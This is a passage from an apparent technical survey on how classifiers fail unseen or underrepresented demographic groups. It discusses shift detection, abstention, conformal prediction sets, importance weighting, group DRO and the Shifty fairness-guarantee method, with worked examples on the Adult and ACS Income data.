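Women's records aren't indistinguishable from men's, though. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, trained a simple linear model to guess people's sex in Adult from the other columns and the income label. It was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing "man". (The same paper reports 94% accuracy for guessing race in the law-school data, which may be less impressive than it sounds. Only about 6% of Wightman's examinees were Black, so if the task was to pick them out, always answering "not Black" would do as well.)

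The linear model was trained on both sexes, so it could learn which records are more common among women. Epistemic uncertainty depends instead on which records are rare among men. Suppose 5% of men and 20% of women do part-time clerical work. A model trained on both sexes will tend to predict that a part-time clerk is a woman. But a training set of 20,000 men still contains 1,000 part-time clerks, which is plenty for the ten models to agree about them.

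The choice of trees may make this worse. A tree can't split on a column that has the same value for every training record, and almost no man in Adult is listed as "wife" in the family relationship column. Models trained on men will therefore not use the value that most clearly marks a married woman, and will make much the same prediction for her as for somebody else with similar schooling and hours. All ten models are trained on the same men in the same way, so they can agree even about people unlike anyone in the training data.

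At the other extreme, red wines differ enough in chemistry from white wines that many fall outside the range of the training data, and epistemic uncertainty identifies them well.

### Choosing which records to collect

Lahoti and colleagues also used epistemic uncertainty to decide which records to add. They set aside a pool of records with known outcomes, added the most uncertain ones to the training data, retrained a logistic regression and measured its accuracy on the unseen group. For heart patients, adding a fifth of the pool raised accuracy from 60% to 90%. Choosing records by confidence, by Trust Score or at random left accuracy around 70%, even with two-fifths of the pool added. For red wine, adding a tenth of the pool raised accuracy by 10 points.

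The gains on Adult and the law-school data were smaller, and the text gives no figures for them. There was probably little to gain, since leaving women out of the Californian income data lowered accuracy for them by only about 1.5 points, and Wightman got essentially the same bar-passage model from white examinees alone as from everyone.

### What features alone can't reveal

Better models of uncertainty would not solve the main problem. Two versions of group B could have members with identical features, but those features could imply the same chances of the outcome as in group A in one version and different chances in the other. A detector that uses only A's records and B's features receives the same input in both cases, so it must raise an alarm equally often in both, and its AUROC for telling the two versions apart is exactly 0.5.

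In the entrance-test example, the classifier is wrong about 10% of low scorers, 30% of middle scorers and 10% of high scorers in group A. With enough records, Risk Advisor's second model will learn those three rates. For group B, which has 30 low, 50 middle and 20 high scorers, it will predict 3 + 15 + 2 = 20 errors. That is correct if both groups have the same pass mark. If B's pass mark is higher, the classifier makes 40 errors, but the second model still predicts 20. Epistemic uncertainty stays close to zero in both cases.

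The warning can also be missing. If B had the same mix of scores as A and only the pass mark differed, errors would rise from 14 to 22 per 100 people with no change in the features.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give a formula that locates the missing information. Let $\ell$ be 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let $r(x,y)$ be the number of times more common the combination of features $x$ and outcome $y$ is in B than in A. As long as every combination found in B also occurs in A, the drop in accuracy is

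$$\text{accuracy in A} - \text{accuracy in B} = E_A\big[(r(x,y)-1)\,\ell\big]$$

where $E_A$ is the average over group A. Only combinations that the classifier gets wrong count towards the drop. A group can differ greatly from A among people whom the classifier gets right, and its accuracy may not suffer. With the higher pass mark for B, the sum looks like this:

| Mistake | Per 100 people in A | $r$ guessed from features | Actual $r$ |
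|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorer who passes | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Middle scorer who fails | 6 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| High scorer who fails | 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **Extra errors per 100 people in B** | | **6** | **26** |

The features show that B has 2.5 times as many middle scorers as A, but not that B's middle scorers fail at a much higher rate than A's. The estimate of 6 is the covariate term of the gap in error, and the 20 errors it leaves out are the relation term.

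How much accuracy loss a features-only estimate misses depends on the case. When the Californian income model was used in Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by 10 points. Relation shift caused about 9 of them, so even a perfect features-only estimate would have predicted a drop of about one point. Where the groups' features don't overlap, epistemic uncertainty can at least flag people who are unlike those in the training data.

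A developer can monitor some measures, such as demographic parity, without knowing the outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also describes a version of demographic parity that compares only people who share some attribute. Neither measure shows whether the predictions are right.

### What a few outcomes would add

A small number of known outcomes from group B can reveal a large relation shift. In the entrance-test example, the second model predicts that the classifier will misclassify 20% of B, but with the higher pass mark it misclassifies 40%. Suppose the developer learns the results of 50 random people in B and raises an alarm if the classifier misclassified 16 or more of them. By the binomial formula, this rule gives a false alarm 3% of the time and catches the shift 90% of the time.

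If the developer suspects the middle band, 20 middle scorers are enough to test for a shift. An alarm at 11 or more errors has a false-alarm rate of 2% and detects the shift 95% of the time.

Detecting small losses takes far more data. To detect an increase in the error rate from 20% to 21.5%, about the size of the loss to women in the Californian income data, a developer would need outcomes for roughly 6,000 people. That assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm, a 90% chance of detection, and exact knowledge of the normal error rate.

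With outcomes for B, the second model also helps separate the two causes of error. Its average estimate for B is the error rate to expect if only the mix of features had changed. Subtracting that from the observed error rate gives an estimate of the relation term, at least where the groups overlap. In the example, this is 40% minus 20%, or 20 points.

A random sample of people is safer for detecting relation shift than a sample of those with the highest epistemic uncertainty, which Lahoti and colleagues used for retraining. Selecting by uncertainty would skip the middle scorers because the training data contains so many of them.

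In practice outcomes arrive gradually, and checking an ordinary confidence interval after each one will sooner or later produce a false alarm by chance. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, describe a solution that Podkopaev and Ramdas published in 2022. It uses a confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval that remains valid however often one looks. The alarm goes off at time $t$ when

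$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$$

where $L_t$ is a lower limit on the average error so far, $U_0$ is an upper limit on the error in the original population and $\varepsilon$ is the increase that the developer is willing to tolerate. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level chosen in advance. The method works for any kind of shift because it tracks actual errors, but the developer must have the outcomes. A lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

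### Later detectors on census and credit data

Amoukou and colleagues at J.P. Morgan adapted that method for cases where no outcomes are available. Like Risk Advisor, their method uses a second model to estimate the classifier's errors, but this model learns from records that the classifier was not trained on. The estimates are poor, and explained less than 30% of the variation in actual errors in tests on tabular data. So the researchers flag cases with estimates above a cutoff instead of averaging the estimates. They use known outcomes from the original population to choose the cutoff, so that at most 20% of the flags are wrong. In use, the method tracks the share of people above the cutoff and raises an alarm if it grows too much.

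The test used income models, each trained on one state's 2014 census data and applied to the other states from 2014 to 2018. The method caught 48% of the harmful changes, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead caught only 1% of the changes, and 19% of its alarms were false.

The method did better on four other datasets, including one of applications for home-equity credit. There, Amoukou and colleagues removed from the training data either most people on one side of a feature's median or everyone in one category, then gradually added them back during use. The method caught 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Removing people by their features doesn't change the relation between features and outcomes, so covariate shift caused all the harm in this test. Between states, relation shift often causes most of the harm, which probably explains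 part of the lower detection rate in the census test. The census test was also stricter, because any increase in error counted as harmful.

The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of people wrongly flagged does not rise in the new population. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings, but checking it for an unseen group requires that group's outcomes, which are missing.

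Nguyen and colleagues' detector, CALD, is for a newer type of model called a prior-fitted network, which has already been trained on millions of artificial datasets. It can therefore take a table of training records as input and make predictions without further training. CALD briefly adjusts the network's last layers toward two goals, classifying a set of known cases from the original population correctly and changing its original predictions for a batch of new people. If the new people resemble the known cases, the goals conflict and the error on the known cases stays high. If they don't, the network can meet both goals, and the unusually low error on the known cases triggers an alarm.

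Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other detectors on 14 datasets. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. By that standard, the shifts in all three of their census and credit datasets were harmless, so the detectors should not have flagged them. The table shows how often some did. TabPFN and TabICL are prior-fitted networks.

| | Adult | Credit default | ACS Income |
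|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy on the new group, in points | +9.4 | −2.8 | −3.1 |
| CALD with TabPFN | 0% | 100% | 2% |
| CALD with TabICL | 0% | 24% | 58% |
| Distance to nearest training records | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 8% | 28% |

On Adult, 12 of the 15 older detectors raised an alarm every time. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features vary together, gave fewer false alarms than CALD on some datasets but missed many moderately harmful shifts. CALD had the best balance overall. Its settings in this comparison were chosen partly using the shifted data, though a fixed setting performed about as well on average. Nguyen and colleagues' proof that CALD works covers only very large shifts, and its main condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it. They also exclude relation shift from the method's scope.

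The definition of harm is the bigger problem for unseen groups. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy on Adult to women's lower base rate. A model trained on men could overestimate women's incomes and still be more accurate for women than for men. In that case, a detector would score higher on this test if it gave no warning.

Uncertainty estimates can also depend too much on how the model was built. *FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) compared several estimates on datasets including Adult and ACS Income. It checked whether the estimates stayed stable under small changes to a model's settings and whether they matched the actual variation in outcomes. Two elaborate methods that count the votes of many models failed both checks, while the simple formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of the outcome, passed both.

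Counting votes discards the models' probabilities. If every model gives a middle scorer a 70% chance of passing, they all vote "pass" and the count shows no uncertainty, although three in ten such students fail. The plain formula gives 0.46, close to its maximum of 0.5. Risk Advisor avoids this fault because it averages probabilities instead of votes. But Rosenblatt and Witter did not leave any group out of the training data, so a good result in their tests is no evidence that an estimate is accurate for an unseen group.

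The audit by Juarez and colleagues addresses the reverse problem, working out who was missing from a model's training data. The auditor can't see the training records but has outcomes for both groups from public data, and compares the suspect model with models trained on balanced data. With the false-alarm rate set at 10%, the audit caught 98% of the Californian income models trained only on men. It caught 80% of the models when men made up 90% of the training data, 41% when they made up 80%, and 15%, barely better than guessing, when they made up 60%. The auditor also has to know which learning algorithm the developer used, and the method relies on models being more accurate on records similar to those they were trained on.

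A positive audit result doesn't mean the missing group is badly served. The audit detected the absence of women from the income data, which did them little harm, about as well as it detected the absence of Asian patients from the warfarin data, which did them a lot. Juarez and colleagues point out that underrepresentation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap in accuracy.

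## Abstaining and giving ranges: who benefits

A warning about an uncertain prediction helps only if somebody acts on it. A classifier can abstain and pass the case to a person, or it can give a set of answers that probably contains the right one. Either method can make a system more reliable on average while helping one group much more than another.

### Deciding only the confident cases

A selective classifier decides a case only if its confidence is above a cutoff, and otherwise abstains. Abstaining raises a group's accuracy on the decided cases if the error rate on the skipped cases is higher than the group's overall error rate, and reduces accuracy if it is lower.

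In the entrance-test example, a model trained on group A decides only when it is at least 80% confident, so it decides about low and high scorers and leaves middle scorers to a person. The last row of the table adds a case in which the test was in group B's second language. Low scorers in B then often know more than their scores suggest, and 60% of them pass.

| | Share decided | Accuracy if the model decides everyone | Accuracy on decided cases |
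|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 86% | 90% |
| Group B, same pass mark | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Group B, higher pass mark | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Group B, test in a second language | 50% | 65% | 60% |

With the higher pass mark, abstaining closes the accuracy gap completely, because the relation shift affects only people for whom the model's confidence was already low. With the language problem, abstaining widens the gap between A and B from 21 points to 30, because the shift affects people for whom the model's confidence is high.

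Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstaining on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text, all of which contain misleading shortcuts. For example, patients treated for fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients. Average accuracy rose in every dataset as the models abstained more, but accuracy for the worst group sometimes fell. Where every group gained, the gains were uneven. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

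Their explanation uses the margin, which combines confidence with correctness. If the model gives its chosen answer a chance $p$, its confidence is

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The margin is $c$ when the answer is right and $-c$ when it is wrong. With a cutoff of τ, the model abstains on margins between −τ and τ. If $F(m)$ is the share of a group with margins below $m$, the group's accuracy on decided cases is

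$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)+F(-\tau)}$$

Jones and colleagues prove that when margins follow a bell curve, or many other symmetric distributions, raising the cutoff steadily increases accuracy if accuracy starts at 50% or more, and steadily decreases it if accuracy starts lower. The three groups below have margins that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The cutoff is also 1, so the model answers only when it assigns its answer a probability of at least 88%.

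| Average margin | Accuracy if the model decides everyone | Share decided | Accuracy on decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The gap between the top two groups grows from 24 points to 27 although both improve, and the bottom group gets worse.

They also compare each classifier with an imaginary one that makes the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but spreads them over the groups at random. If both groups start above 50%, a classifier can match this benchmark for the worst group at every cutoff only if

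$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)} \le \frac{1-A_{\text{others}}}{1-A_{\text{worst}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy before abstention and $f(0)$ measures how common borderline cases are in a group. So a group with many more errors meets the condition only if it also has many more borderline cases. For the top two rows of the table, the left side is 0.63 and the right side is 0.40, so the condition fails.

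Yes-or-no classifiers seldom misclassify most members of a whole sex or race, but they often do so for smaller groups, such as high earners of one race. Konti and colleagues' income network correctly identified only 8% of the high earners in the group where it did worst. If the distribution of margins among those high earners is roughly bell-shaped, abstaining would lower that figure further.

### Predictions that flip between equally good models

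Sometimes a prediction would have been different if the developer had happened to draw slightly different training records. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this by training 101 models on random resamples of the same data. If $B_0$ of the $B$ models answer "no" and $B_1$ answer "yes", a person's self-consistency is

$$SC = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

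This is the chance that two of the models, picked at random, agree. It is 1 if they all agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. Cooper and colleagues abstain when it is below 0.75, so at least 87 of the 101 models have to agree for a prediction to be made.

On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, nearly a quarter of people had a self-consistency of about 0.5, so a given model's prediction for them was about as hard to guess as a coin flip. The figures were almost identical across racial groups. On Adult, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions for men were less consistent than those for women, so the system abstained more often for men.

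Error on the declined Adult cases was close to 40%, compared with 8% on the cases the system decided and 17% for a single model that decided every case. These figures imply that the system declined very roughly a quarter of people. A second version, which combined models into small committees before counting votes, declined fewer people and declined men and women at more equal rates, but its error on decided cases was 14%.

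Cooper and colleagues conclude that most standard benchmarks show little unfairness once a system stops making arbitrary predictions, though Adult is an exception. For single models on Adult, they report false negative rates of 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women. These are probably shares of all men and all women, not of high earners, because the high earners that Chen and colleagues' forest missed made up similar shares of all men (11.9%) and all women (4.9%). If so, the women's figure is low mainly because few women are high earners, and the models miss a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men.

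On mortgage records from New York, abstaining lowered the same measure from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic or Latino people and from 9.4% to 2.2% for everyone else. Both groups benefited, but the gap between them grew slightly.

Like epistemic uncertainty, self-consistency can't detect relation shift in an unseen group, because all 101 models are trained only on group A. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that models can agree perfectly and still be wrong.

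### Less error, but similar gaps

Rosenblatt and Witter tested self-consistency in FairlyUncertain, where it was one of the two vote-counting methods that failed. To measure stability, they changed the depth of the decision trees and recorded how much each person's uncertainty estimate moved. To measure calibration, they converted the estimates into predicted chances and calculated how surprising the actual outcomes would be (the negative log-likelihood), with lower values being better on both measures.

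| Estimate of uncertainty, on Adult | Largest spread for any one person | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the models' predictions | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Selective ensemble (tests whether the vote differs from an even split) | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Self-consistency | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The calibration test favors the simple formula, since its model was trained to minimize the same measure. Self-consistency is also meant for a different purpose, measuring disagreement between models. But Rosenblatt and Witter ran a second test that required no conversion. They sorted people by estimated uncertainty and checked whether outcomes were less predictable for those with higher estimates. This relationship was clear for two of the methods, but not for the two that count votes.

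The models could then abstain on up to a quarter of cases. The table shows the results for the simple formula. The parity gap is the difference between the groups in the share of people who get a positive prediction. The error-rate gap is the larger of the differences between the groups in true positive rate and false positive rate.

| Data, groups compared by | Share decided | Error | Parity gap, in points | Error-rate gap, in points |
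|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income, race | 83% | 22.0% → 17.6% | 18.1 → 19.4 | 16.5 → 15.3 |
| Adult, sex | 90% | 13.9% → 10.6% | 16.8 → 15.3 | 9.2 → 12.2 |
| German credit, age | 93% | 25.1% → 23.2% | 12.9 → 10.7 | 14.7 → 14.3 |
| COMPAS, sex | 89% | 31.6% → 29.2% | 19.4 → 20.6 | 18.8 → 19.9 |
| Bank marketing, age | 92% | 9.2% → 6.7% | 1.2 → 0.7 | 5.3 → 4.3 |

Error fell in every dataset, but some gaps widened and others narrowed, mostly within the variation between runs. German credit has only 1,000 records, so its gaps are especially uncertain.

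Rosenblatt and Witter's findings conflict less with one of Cooper and colleagues' main claims than Rosenblatt and Witter suggest when they say the two seem directly opposed. The parity gap was unlikely to close, because the base rates for men and women in Adult differ by about 19 points, and even a perfect classifier would reproduce that difference. The self-consistency method also abstained on only 2% of Adult cases in Rosenblatt and Witter's comparison, far fewer than in Cooper and colleagues' experiment. Still, Rosenblatt and Witter's results give a developer no reason to expect that abstaining will make outcomes more equal.

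### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the truth at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. That rate is its **coverage**. The usual method has four steps:

1. Set aside $n$ calibration records that the classifier did not train on.
2. Give each record a score, such as 1 minus the chance the classifier gave to the true outcome.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the cutoff. Here α is the share of misses the user will accept. With 99 records and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest score.
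4. For a new person, include every answer whose own score is no higher than the cutoff.

*FedCF* (Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method makes no assumptions about the classifier. The method requires only that the calibration records and the new case are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same population. Coverage is then at least $1-\alpha$ on average.

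The coverage guarantee applies to the whole population, not to each group. Suppose one group makes up 80% of people and the sets contain the true answer for 93% of them, but for only 78% of everyone else. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 78% = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. But the sets miss the true answer for 22% of the smaller group and only 7% of the larger one.

If group B has no calibration records, the guarantee doesn't cover it. In the entrance-test example, calibrating on A with a target of 80% gives a cutoff of 0.3. Low scorers get the set "fail" and everyone else gets "pass". These sets are right for 86% of A, but for only 60% of B if B has the higher pass mark. The income sets that researchers calibrated in New York and used in South Dakota fell short of their target for a similar reason.

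Raising the coverage target to 90% gives a cutoff of 0.7, so people with middle scores get both answers, which rules nothing out. Coverage is then 92% in A and 95% in B, but half of B gets both answers, compared with a fifth of A. An auditor who checked only coverage would therefore overestimate how well the method works for B.

### Calibrating each group separately

The standard way to give every group the promised coverage is to calculate a separate cutoff from each group's calibration records, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. It requires outcomes for people in B, and the developer has to know each new person's group.

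The method also needs enough calibration records from each group. With a 90% target and fewer than nine records for a group, it has to include every possible answer. With 99 records, the group's actual coverage is typically about 3 points away from 90%, and with 999, about 1 point. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tilted Mondrian* that dividing calibration data into ever smaller cells makes coverage unstable.

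Srinivasan and colleagues give a minimum for a related method, which limits the coverage gap between groups for a favorable outcome such as loan approval. The method works across several institutions that can't share their records. To keep the gap below $c$ across $K$ institutions, it needs at least

$$\frac{2K}{c}$$

labeled cases for each combination of group and favorable outcome. Five banks that want to keep the gap below 5 points would need 200 of each between them. With fewer, the method can meet the limit only by adding the favorable answer to everybody's set. An earlier version of the method, for a single institution, does not need to know new people's group membership, which matters where a lender has no record of race.

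Calibrating separately for each group usually produces larger prediction sets for the group that the model predicts less well. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, predicted income brackets from ACS Income and calibrated separately by race. The average set grew from 5.35 brackets to 7.16, while overall coverage stayed at about 90%.

### Whether equal coverage makes decisions fairer

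Many researchers have judged the fairness of prediction sets by whether coverage is equal across groups. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether equal coverage leads to fairer decisions when people use the sets. They paid 600 participants to identify occupations from photos or short biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. Some participants got no help, and others saw sets from different methods. The study compared groups of people in the photos, biographies and recordings, not groups of participants.

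For each group, the researchers calculated how much the sets improved the odds of a correct answer. They then divided the largest improvement by the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means that the sets helped all groups equally. Liu and colleagues later repeated the comparison with language models in place of the participants.

| Task, groups compared by | People, one cutoff for all | People, a cutoff per group | Language models, one cutoff for all | Language models, a cutoff per group |
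|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, age | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| Biographies, sex | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Voices, sex | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.79 |

Sets with equal coverage produced more unequal benefits in all three tasks. With separate cutoffs for the photos, participants' odds of being right about older people were 0.91 times their odds with no help, though the difference was not statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues argue that people benefit from short sets, and that equalizing coverage makes sets longer for groups that are already hard to classify. They recommend equalizing average set size instead.

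One of their own results fits poorly with that recommendation. Similar set sizes may help, but they don't guarantee equal benefits. A third method gave men's and women's biographies sets of nearly identical average size, yet it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.91 for women and only 1.42 for men, which is as unequal as the result with separate cutoffs.

Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to five calibration methods and added the ACS Income task. In all four tasks, methods with smaller gaps in set size between groups tended to help the groups more equally, but those with smaller gaps in coverage tended to help them less equally. The language models reproduced the order of the human results but not their magnitude, so they are a rough guide at best. The two studies also share authors, and an independent trial with people would be more convincing than another simulation.

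Liu and colleagues favor setting a cutoff for each cluster of similar answers and using the same cutoffs for all demographic groups. On ACS Income, this achieved 90% coverage with an average of 5.33 income brackets per prediction, about as many as with a single cutoff for everyone.

Gao and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, show that both standards can mislead. Equal coverage for men and women overall can hide large differences within occupations. In one set of biographies, the largest gap between men and women in the same occupation was 16 points. Their method, which adjusts the scores within each group before calibration, reduced the largest gap to 9 points with almost no change in average set size. For income by race, it reduced the largest gap within an education level from 3.3 points to 2.4. Because each group's overall coverage stays fixed, raising coverage for one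 part of a group lowers it for another part.

Average set size has a similar weakness. A group can have smaller sets overall because more of its members are in easy-to-predict categories, even if its members get larger sets than comparable people in the other group. In the ACS Income data, most of the conflict between the overall comparison by race and the comparisons within education levels disappeared when Gao and colleagues reweighted the groups to have similar profiles.

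In a yes-or-no decision such as a loan, a set with both answers amounts to an abstention. If no set is empty, equal average set size therefore means deferring the same share of each group. To defer only a fifth of B in the entrance-test example, the system would have to give a definite answer to about 30 of the 50 middle scorers, and with the higher pass mark most of those answers would be wrong.

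### Who waits for a human decision

Cooper and colleagues argue that abstaining more often for one group can be better than giving that group inaccurate and arbitrary predictions. But people whose cases go to a human reviewer have to wait. If a review takes ten days and automatic decisions are immediate, the average wait in the entrance-test example is two days for A and five for B.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the reviewer. Suppose the higher pass mark applies and the reviewer is right about 80% of middle scorers in each group. Overall accuracy rises from 60% to 85% in B and from 86% to 88% in A, so B waits longer but gains much more. Now suppose the reviewer learned from the same past students as the model and assumes that middle scorers usually pass. The reviewer will be wrong about 35 of B's 50 middle scorers, just as the model was, and B's accuracy will still be 60% despite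 the wait.

Research on abstention has mostly left open the question of who benefits. Jones and colleagues leave the drawbacks of abstaining, and the fairness of abstaining at different rates, to future work. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2025 study by Tasar proposed measuring the deferral gap, the difference between groups in the share of cases sent for review. But that study used random decisions in place of a reviewer's, so it can't show whether people whose cases were sent for review got better decisions.

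## Training methods meant to protect the group with little data

The methods in this section change how the classifier learns, whereas warnings, abstentions and sets of answers leave it unchanged. Importance weighting needs group B's features but not its outcomes, so a developer can try it even when B is an unseen group. Most of the other methods below need some records with outcomes from every group, so they suit a small group better than an unseen one.

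### Weighting the records that resemble group B

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over group A's records. Importance weighting minimizes a weighted average instead, in which a record with features $x$ counts

$$w(x) = \frac{p_B(x)}{p_A(x)}$$

times. If a kind of person is five times as common in B as in A, each such record counts five times. To estimate the weights, a developer can train a second classifier to tell A's records from B's, as Liu and colleagues did with Californian and Puerto Rican records.

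In the entrance-test example, low scorers in group A get a weight of 1.5, middle scorers 2.5 and high scorers one-third. Group A's weighted records then have the same mix of scores as group B's.

Giving the scarcer group extra weight changes the predictions only if the model is too simple to fit every kind of person. A model that estimates each band separately gives chances of 10%, 70% and 90% with or without weights. A straight line can't pass through all three. Fitted to A's records, it gives middle scorers a 55% chance and predicts that 51% of B will pass. With the same pass mark for both groups, 56% do. With weights, the line gives middle scorers a 60% chance and predicts B's pass rate correctly. This may be why extra weight made little difference to flexible models such as Rolf and colleagues' random forests and Blattner and Nelson's boosted trees.

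Weighting becomes unreliable when the groups barely overlap. Suppose half of group B works part-time, but only 10 of the 1,000 people in group A do. Each of those 10 records gets a weight of 50, and together they make up half the total weight. If 70% of part-time workers have the outcome, there is a 5% chance that fewer than half of these 10 do. The model would then learn the wrong answer for half of group B.

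A standard measure of this problem is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give an average about as precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If a feature is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and the group averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, $n$ records are worth about $n\,e^{-d^2}$ records.

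| Distance between the groups' averages, in standard deviations | Effective size of 10,000 records |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,679 |
| 1.2 (the gap in law-school grades between Black and white graduates) | 2,369 |
| 2 | 183 |
| 3 | 1 |

Small differences in many features add up. Four independent features that each differ by one standard deviation are as harmful as a single feature that differs by two. Developers often cap the largest weights, which makes the results steadier, but the weighted records then no longer match group B.

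Importance weighting can't correct for relation shift, because the weights contain no information about B's outcomes. With the higher pass mark, the weighted model still makes 40 errors per 100 people in B.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever group the model serves worst. (A loss is a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions.) Konti and colleagues write the problem as

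$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, and the group weights $q_g$ add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice, training shifts the weights gradually:

1. Calculate each group's average loss.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where η sets the speed, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
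3. Adjust the model slightly to reduce the weighted loss, and start again.

Suppose a minority starts with a weight of 10% and a loss of 0.6, the majority has a loss of 0.3, and η is 1. If the losses stayed the same, the minority's weight would reach 69% after ten rounds. Normally its loss falls as its weight rises, which slows the shift.

Unlike importance weighting, group DRO can respond to relation shift, because it uses the group's outcomes. Suppose group B has the higher pass mark and the model can't use group membership. If the model predicts that middle scorers pass, it makes 14 errors per 100 people in A and 40 in B. If it predicts that they fail, it makes 22 in A and 20 in B. Group DRO selects the second rule because the worst group then has 22 errors instead of 40. A model that could use group membership would avoid the extra errors in A by predicting that middle scorers pass in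 A and fail in B.

We can't calculate $L_B$ without records from B, and an estimate from only a few records may be far off. Konti and colleagues try to guard against this by moving each training record in the direction that most increases the model's loss minus a penalty for the distance moved. The model then has to do well on people slightly different from those in the sample. But the method needs real records from each group as starting points.

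### Shifty: a guarantee, or no model

A model may satisfy a fairness rule when its developer tests it and break the rule later because the mix of people has changed. To prevent this, Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, designed a method called Shifty. It works in four steps:

1. The developer chooses a fairness rule, an acceptable risk of breaking it (5% in the experiments) and either the groups' new shares of the population or a range for each share.
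2. Shifty splits the records in half and uses one half to look for a model that seems accurate and fair under the new shares.
3. It uses the other half to calculate an upper limit on the model's unfairness. Each record counts in proportion to its group's new share divided by its old share.
4. If the limit satisfies the rule, Shifty returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The upper limit in step 3 is

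$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \phi_i H_i \;+\; 1.65\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $H_i$ is what the rule measures for person $i$, $\phi_i$ is the weight, $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their product, and 1.65 corresponds to a 5% risk in a large sample. If the developer gave ranges, Shifty uses the highest limit that any mix within them produces.

For example, suppose a model's false positive rate for women must be below 20%, and the mix of groups stays the same. If the rate is 17% in a test on 400 women, its upper limit is 20.1% and Shifty returns no model. With 1,000 women, the same rate has an upper limit of 19.0%, so the model passes.

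The guarantee assumes that the groups' shares change but each group otherwise stays the same. The groups can therefore differ in how features relate to outcomes, but every group needs some records, because an old share of zero would make its weight infinite.

One of the two experiments used the records of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university to predict from entrance-exam scores whether a student's grade average would be above 3.0 out of 4. The models had to treat men and women alike while the racial mix changed. In the most demanding part of that change, one racial group grew from 0.6% of students to 30%, and the largest group shrank from 87% to 60%. About 260 students in the full dataset then had to represent nearly a third of the new population, with a weight of about 50 each. This reduced the effective sample size to about a fifteenth of the actual number of records.

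Shifty's rate of returning unfair models never exceeded the 5% limit. Under two fairness rules about the share of men and women who get a positive prediction, its models were about as accurate as those from methods without that limit. Under three rules about error rates, it usually returned no model. This was reasonable, since every other method broke those three rules in more than 5% of runs. But Giguere and colleagues created the new populations by resampling the original records, which guaranteed that the method's main assumption held. A real change in who applies to a university could easily violate it.

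The other experiment used Adult, with fairness between Black and white people and a changing share of men and women. Giguere and colleagues found that the guarantee reduced accuracy very little. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) report much larger losses on Adult, where Shifty's accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower than that of a model without a fairness rule. At some settings on Adult or COMPAS, Shifty returned no model in as many as half of the runs.

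Part of the disagreement may come from stricter limits on the gap between the groups' shares of positive predictions. Giguere and colleagues allowed 5 points, while Taturyan and colleagues tried limits as low as half a point. Strict limits can't explain all of it, though, and the search for a good model must also have failed. A program that answers "no" for everyone has no gap and is right for about 76% of the people in Adult. Logistic regression is right for about 85%, so a loss of 30 points would leave Shifty at about 55%.

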